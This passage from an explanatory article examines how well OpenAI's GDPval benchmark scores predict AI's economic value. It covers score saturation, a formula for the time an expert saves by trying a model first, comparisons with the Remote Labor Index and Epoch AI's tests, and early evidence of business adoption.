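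The later gains are still real, since a model trained to build better spreadsheets is more useful to anyone who needs one. GPT-5.4 also improved on tests with no direct connection to GDPval. For example, the score rose from 47% to 75% on OSWorld-Verified, where a model operates a desktop computer. But practice can raise a test score faster than it raises the ability to do unfamiliar work, so the rise from 39% to 85% probably somewhat overstates the general improvement. The launch scores of Claude, Gemini and Grok don't have this problem because the tasks were not yet public.

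Testing a model on tasks written after its training finished would show how much of the gain carries over to new tasks. Artificial Analysis now keeps more of its overall index's test data secret to make gaming harder, but GDPval-AA still uses the public tasks.

### Whether the test has an upper limit

The score against professionals can't exceed 100%, although OpenAI claims that GDPval has no upper limit. GPT-5.5 had only 15 points left to gain, and random disagreement among graders would probably keep even a flawless model below 100%.

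Comparing models with each other gives scores room to rise again, as OpenAI predicted. GPT-5.6 Sol's 254-point lead over GPT-5.5 in the July table means it would win about 81% of their comparisons, a difference the old score could hardly have shown. But OpenAI had proposed replacing only the opponent, and Artificial Analysis also replaced the graders.

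## What a high score says about economic value

Premise 4 is that we can learn something about AI's economic impact from GDPval's results before we can learn it from adoption. OpenAI made its boldest economic claim in the launch announcement, reporting that leading models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts. OpenAI immediately added that these figures cover only the model's running time and what OpenAI charges for it. They leave out the oversight, repeated attempts and integration that a real workplace needs.

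Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 is 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper than the professionals. These ratios ignore quality, so a bad model can have the best ratios. GPT-4o was 327 times faster and 5,172 times cheaper, but it matched or beat the professionals only one time in eight.

### What an expert saves by trying the model first

Patwardhan and colleagues also worked out a more realistic case. An expert gives the task to a model, reviews the result and, if it isn't good enough, does the whole task from scratch. The expected time is

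*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

where *M* is the model's running time, *R* is the expert's review time, *w* is the model's win rate and *H* is the time the expert needs without AI. The expert always spends *M* + *R*, and spends *H* as well whenever the model fails. The paper defines *w* as wins only, but the 39% it uses for GPT-5 is almost exactly that model's share of wins plus ties. Including ties makes sense here, since work as good as the professional's is good enough to use.

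On average, *H* was 404 minutes and *R* was 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes. The expected time is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. This saves the expert 44 minutes and makes the work 1.12 times faster. The cost falls from $361 to about $307.

If the expert keeps asking the model until it succeeds, the model needs 1/*w* attempts on average, and the expected time is (*M* + *R*)/*w*. For GPT-5 that is about 291 minutes, or 1.39 times faster than the expert working alone.

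| Model | Win rate | Speed of model alone | With one attempt | With unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

One attempt saves time only if *wH* is greater than *M* + *R*. With GPT-5's figures, that requires a win rate above about 28%. GPT-4o was far below this and would have slowed the expert down, while o4-mini would have made little difference to the time taken. This helps OpenAI's case, because it shows how a score can rise for some time with no economic effect and then start to matter, and someone watching only the economy would not have seen that threshold getting closer.

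By the same formula, even a model that never lost would leave the expert with 109 minutes of review per task, so the work could be at most about 3.6 times faster. GPT-5.5's 84.9% implies a 2.3-fold gain if the other quantities stay the same. Halving the review time would raise that to 3.4-fold, nearly as much as a perfect win rate would. At today's scores, much of the remaining value depends on how quickly people can check a model's work, or whether they can safely skip checking it, neither of which GDPval's score measures.

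### How far the estimate depends on its assumptions

Several of the assumptions may understate the model's usefulness. The review time comes from graders who were seeing a task for the first time and also had to read the request and compare competing deliverables. A manager who assigned the task would already know what it required. If review took half as long, one attempt with GPT-5 would make the work 1.32 times as fast, instead of 1.12 times.

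The calculation also leaves out review of the professional's own work, although Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that such review is common. Adding 109 minutes of review whenever a human does the task raises the gain to 1.20-fold.

The estimated speedup changes more if deliverables that lose to an expert's are no longer all treated as unusable. By the experts' severity ratings, only about 18% of GPT-5's deliverables were unfit for use. If an employer accepted everything else, the work would go 2.2 times faster. Some of that gain would come from accepting worse work, which may be acceptable for an internal memo but not for a court filing.

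Other assumptions bias the estimate in the model's favor. It multiplies an average win rate by an average task length, but GPT-5 did worse on longer tasks, which take the most time to redo. Suppose half the tasks take 100 minutes and GPT-5 succeeds on 50% of them, while the other half take 708 minutes and it succeeds on 28%. The averages are still 404 minutes and 39%, but the expected time rises to 393 minutes and the saving almost disappears. Experts can avoid some of this loss by choosing which tasks to give the model. A ten-hour task that takes two hours to review is worth trying at a win rate just above 20%, but a two-hour task that takes 90 minutes to review needs a win rate of at least 75%.

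The figure for unlimited attempts has a similar weakness, because it assumes each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the last. Patwardhan and colleagues think this underestimates the model, since the expert would improve the instructions and review faster with practice. But a failure is also evidence that the task is hard for that model. If GPT-5 succeeded 68% of the time on half the tasks and 10% on the rest, its average would still be 39%, but retrying until it succeeded would take an average of almost 11 hours per task, and a sensible expert would give up long before that.

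The calculation also omits the cost of serious mistakes. Experts rated nearly 2% of GPT-5's deliverables catastrophic, and one attempt saves about $54 per task. If reviewers missed one catastrophic deliverable in ten, an average loss of about $30,000 per missed mistake would cancel the saving. Professionals make such mistakes too, so including these costs could raise or lower the estimated saving.

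Depending on these assumptions, GPT-5 could have saved an expert almost no time or roughly doubled their speed, both far less than a 100-fold speedup.

### What the results could mean for jobs

Jack Clark of Anthropic, which made the top-scoring model at launch, was among the most enthusiastic about the results. He suggested in his newsletter, Import AI, that GDPval could become for the whole economy what SWE-Bench had been for coding. He repeated the claim of 100-fold savings without OpenAI's caveat and predicted that "extremely strange things will happen to the economy". He was more careful about timing in the same issue, writing that the size of AI's effects depends on how fast it spreads and how capable it becomes, neither of which anyone yet knows.

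A difference in review time, *R*, weakens the comparison with SWE-Bench. Automated tests keep *R* small for bug fixes, whereas GDPval's graders needed nearly two hours to review an average task. Even if models become equally good at both kinds of work, businesses may adopt them more slowly for work that takes longer to check.

Chatterji expected jobs to change rather than disappear, telling Axios that "your job is going to be different", perhaps with a different set of tasks. The savings formula is consistent with either outcome. With a 1.12-fold gain, a team of nine doing only GDPval-style tasks could produce the same work with eight people, or about an eighth more work with nine. Which happens depends largely on whether customers want more of the work when it gets cheaper.

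The effect on a whole job also depends on how much of the job consists of such tasks. If they take up a quarter of someone's week, the 2.3-fold gain implied by GPT-5.5's score would free about 14% of that person's time.

Transformer objected that OpenAI's picture of AI taking the routine work ignores how people become experts. Junior lawyers spend years drafting memos before they argue important cases. If models write the memos, many firms will stop hiring juniors, who will then have no way to become experts. GDPval contains no data on hiring to test this forecast. But the objection points to a gap in the savings calculation, which relies on an experienced professional to review every deliverable. A firm that saves money by no longer training juniors will eventually run short of reviewers.

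### Evidence from whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests whether AI can take over entire commissions. It contains 240 projects, most bought from freelancers who had already completed the work (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). Each has a client's brief, input files and the freelancer's deliverable. The projects include 3D modelling, architecture, video, audio and data analysis, and took people a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9.

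Human evaluators decide whether the AI's work satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's, and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Like GDPval's wins plus ties, it counts matching the human as a success, but the results are very different. The best agent at launch in October 2025 passed 2.5% of projects.

A model can match or beat professionals in most GDPval comparisons and still fail more than 90% of the freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives later figures for two OpenAI models. GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 70.9% of GDPval comparisons but passed only 2.5% of the projects. GPT-5.5 reached 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the projects.

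The type of work probably matters more to the gap than its length, which doesn't explain the gap on its own. The models' success fell as human completion time rose on GDPval, but not among the freelance projects. GDPval has many documents and spreadsheets, whereas the freelance projects lean towards design and media, where an agent must operate specialised software and inspect the result. On one floor-plan project, GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking bathroom picture from an image generator alongside a crude 3D model that didn't match it.

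Mazeika and colleagues conclude that GDPval shows a large potential for helping workers but cannot measure the automation of complete projects. The distinction is fair, but their own test covers only 23 of the 64 categories of work on the freelance platform Upwork and excludes projects that require interaction with people. It also provides little evidence about employees who mostly produce the reports and spreadsheets that models handle well.

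Scores on the index are rising fast. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. Early reports, including Import AI (2026), gave Fable 5 16.1%. Evaluators had graded only 218 of its 240 projects at that point, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Part of the rise comes from a better set-up, in which one AI agent revises each deliverable after a second agent criticises it. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since these tests, so the top score is probably higher now.

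GDPval's machine-graded version also put Fable 5 well ahead of GPT-5.5, which suggests that GDPval and the freelance-project test partly measure the same ability. GDPval may therefore have been an early sign of progress on whole projects, but its percentages didn't show what share of those projects a model could complete. Machine grading could make this problem worse. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge on the freelance projects, the judge ranked the models almost correctly but gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the human evaluators' figure.

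The freelance projects also weaken the claim that AI is almost free compared with people. GPT-5 cost less than a dollar per GDPval task, but the Center allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. The average project cost $633, so if success doesn't depend on price, a client who tried Fable 5 before hiring a freelancer would save an average of about $100 per project in freelancer fees. An attempt that used the full $150 would cost more than that, even before anyone checked the work.

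### Evidence from offices and the wider economy

Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that neither of those newer models, nor any of the four others tested, met the employee standard. Epoch AI is a single research group, but its tasks require models to gather context and use tools, which GDPval mostly does not.

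Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark scores have outpaced economic effects. Benchmarks often compare models with earlier models rather than with people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train for them. GDPval avoided the first two problems at launch by comparing models' work with that of professionals and having professionals grade it. But developers have been able to train for GDPval since OpenAI published the tasks.

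The most direct test of GDPval's predictive value is still OpenAI's December study of business customers, which found a weak link between GDPval gains and usage. Weekly requests to the most capable models per active business user did rise 3.5-fold from 20 April to 22 November 2026, while all requests rose 1.4-fold, Newsroom America reports. But the study measured proportional growth, so a department that had barely used the best models could show rapid growth after a small increase in use. It also related usage to GPT-5.6's improvement, so even a strong correlation would have shown that use responds to a new model within months, not that GDPval predicts output years ahead.

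Use also varies widely among firms that can buy the same models. In OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, the top 10% of firms generated 8.3 times as much AI output per active user in June as typical firms did, up from 2.6 times in January. OpenAI measured output in tokens, the small units of text that models produce, and acknowledged that they are an imperfect measure of business value. Still, a capability score cannot explain a gap between firms with access to the same models, so the cause must lie in the firms themselves, for example in the kind of work they do or how they have organised it around AI.

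AI's clearest effect on the economy as a whole so far comes from the cost of building it. Carollo and colleagues report that investment in data centres has risen sharply, as have prices for inputs such as memory chips. They think the recent pickup in US productivity probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They completed most of their analysis in June 2026, only about six months after OpenAI first reported a model at or above expert level on GDPval, so their findings would easily fit a lag between AI's capability and its wider economic effects.

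OpenAI never specified how long economic effects should lag behind GDPval scores, and without a time limit, weak effects can't count against GDPval as a leading indicator. A prediction about particular occupations would be easier to test. If the score is informative, the occupations where models improve most should later show larger changes in output per worker, pay or hiring than otherwise similar occupations. OpenAI could make that comparison more reliable by scoring models on the full set of tasks instead of the gold subset.
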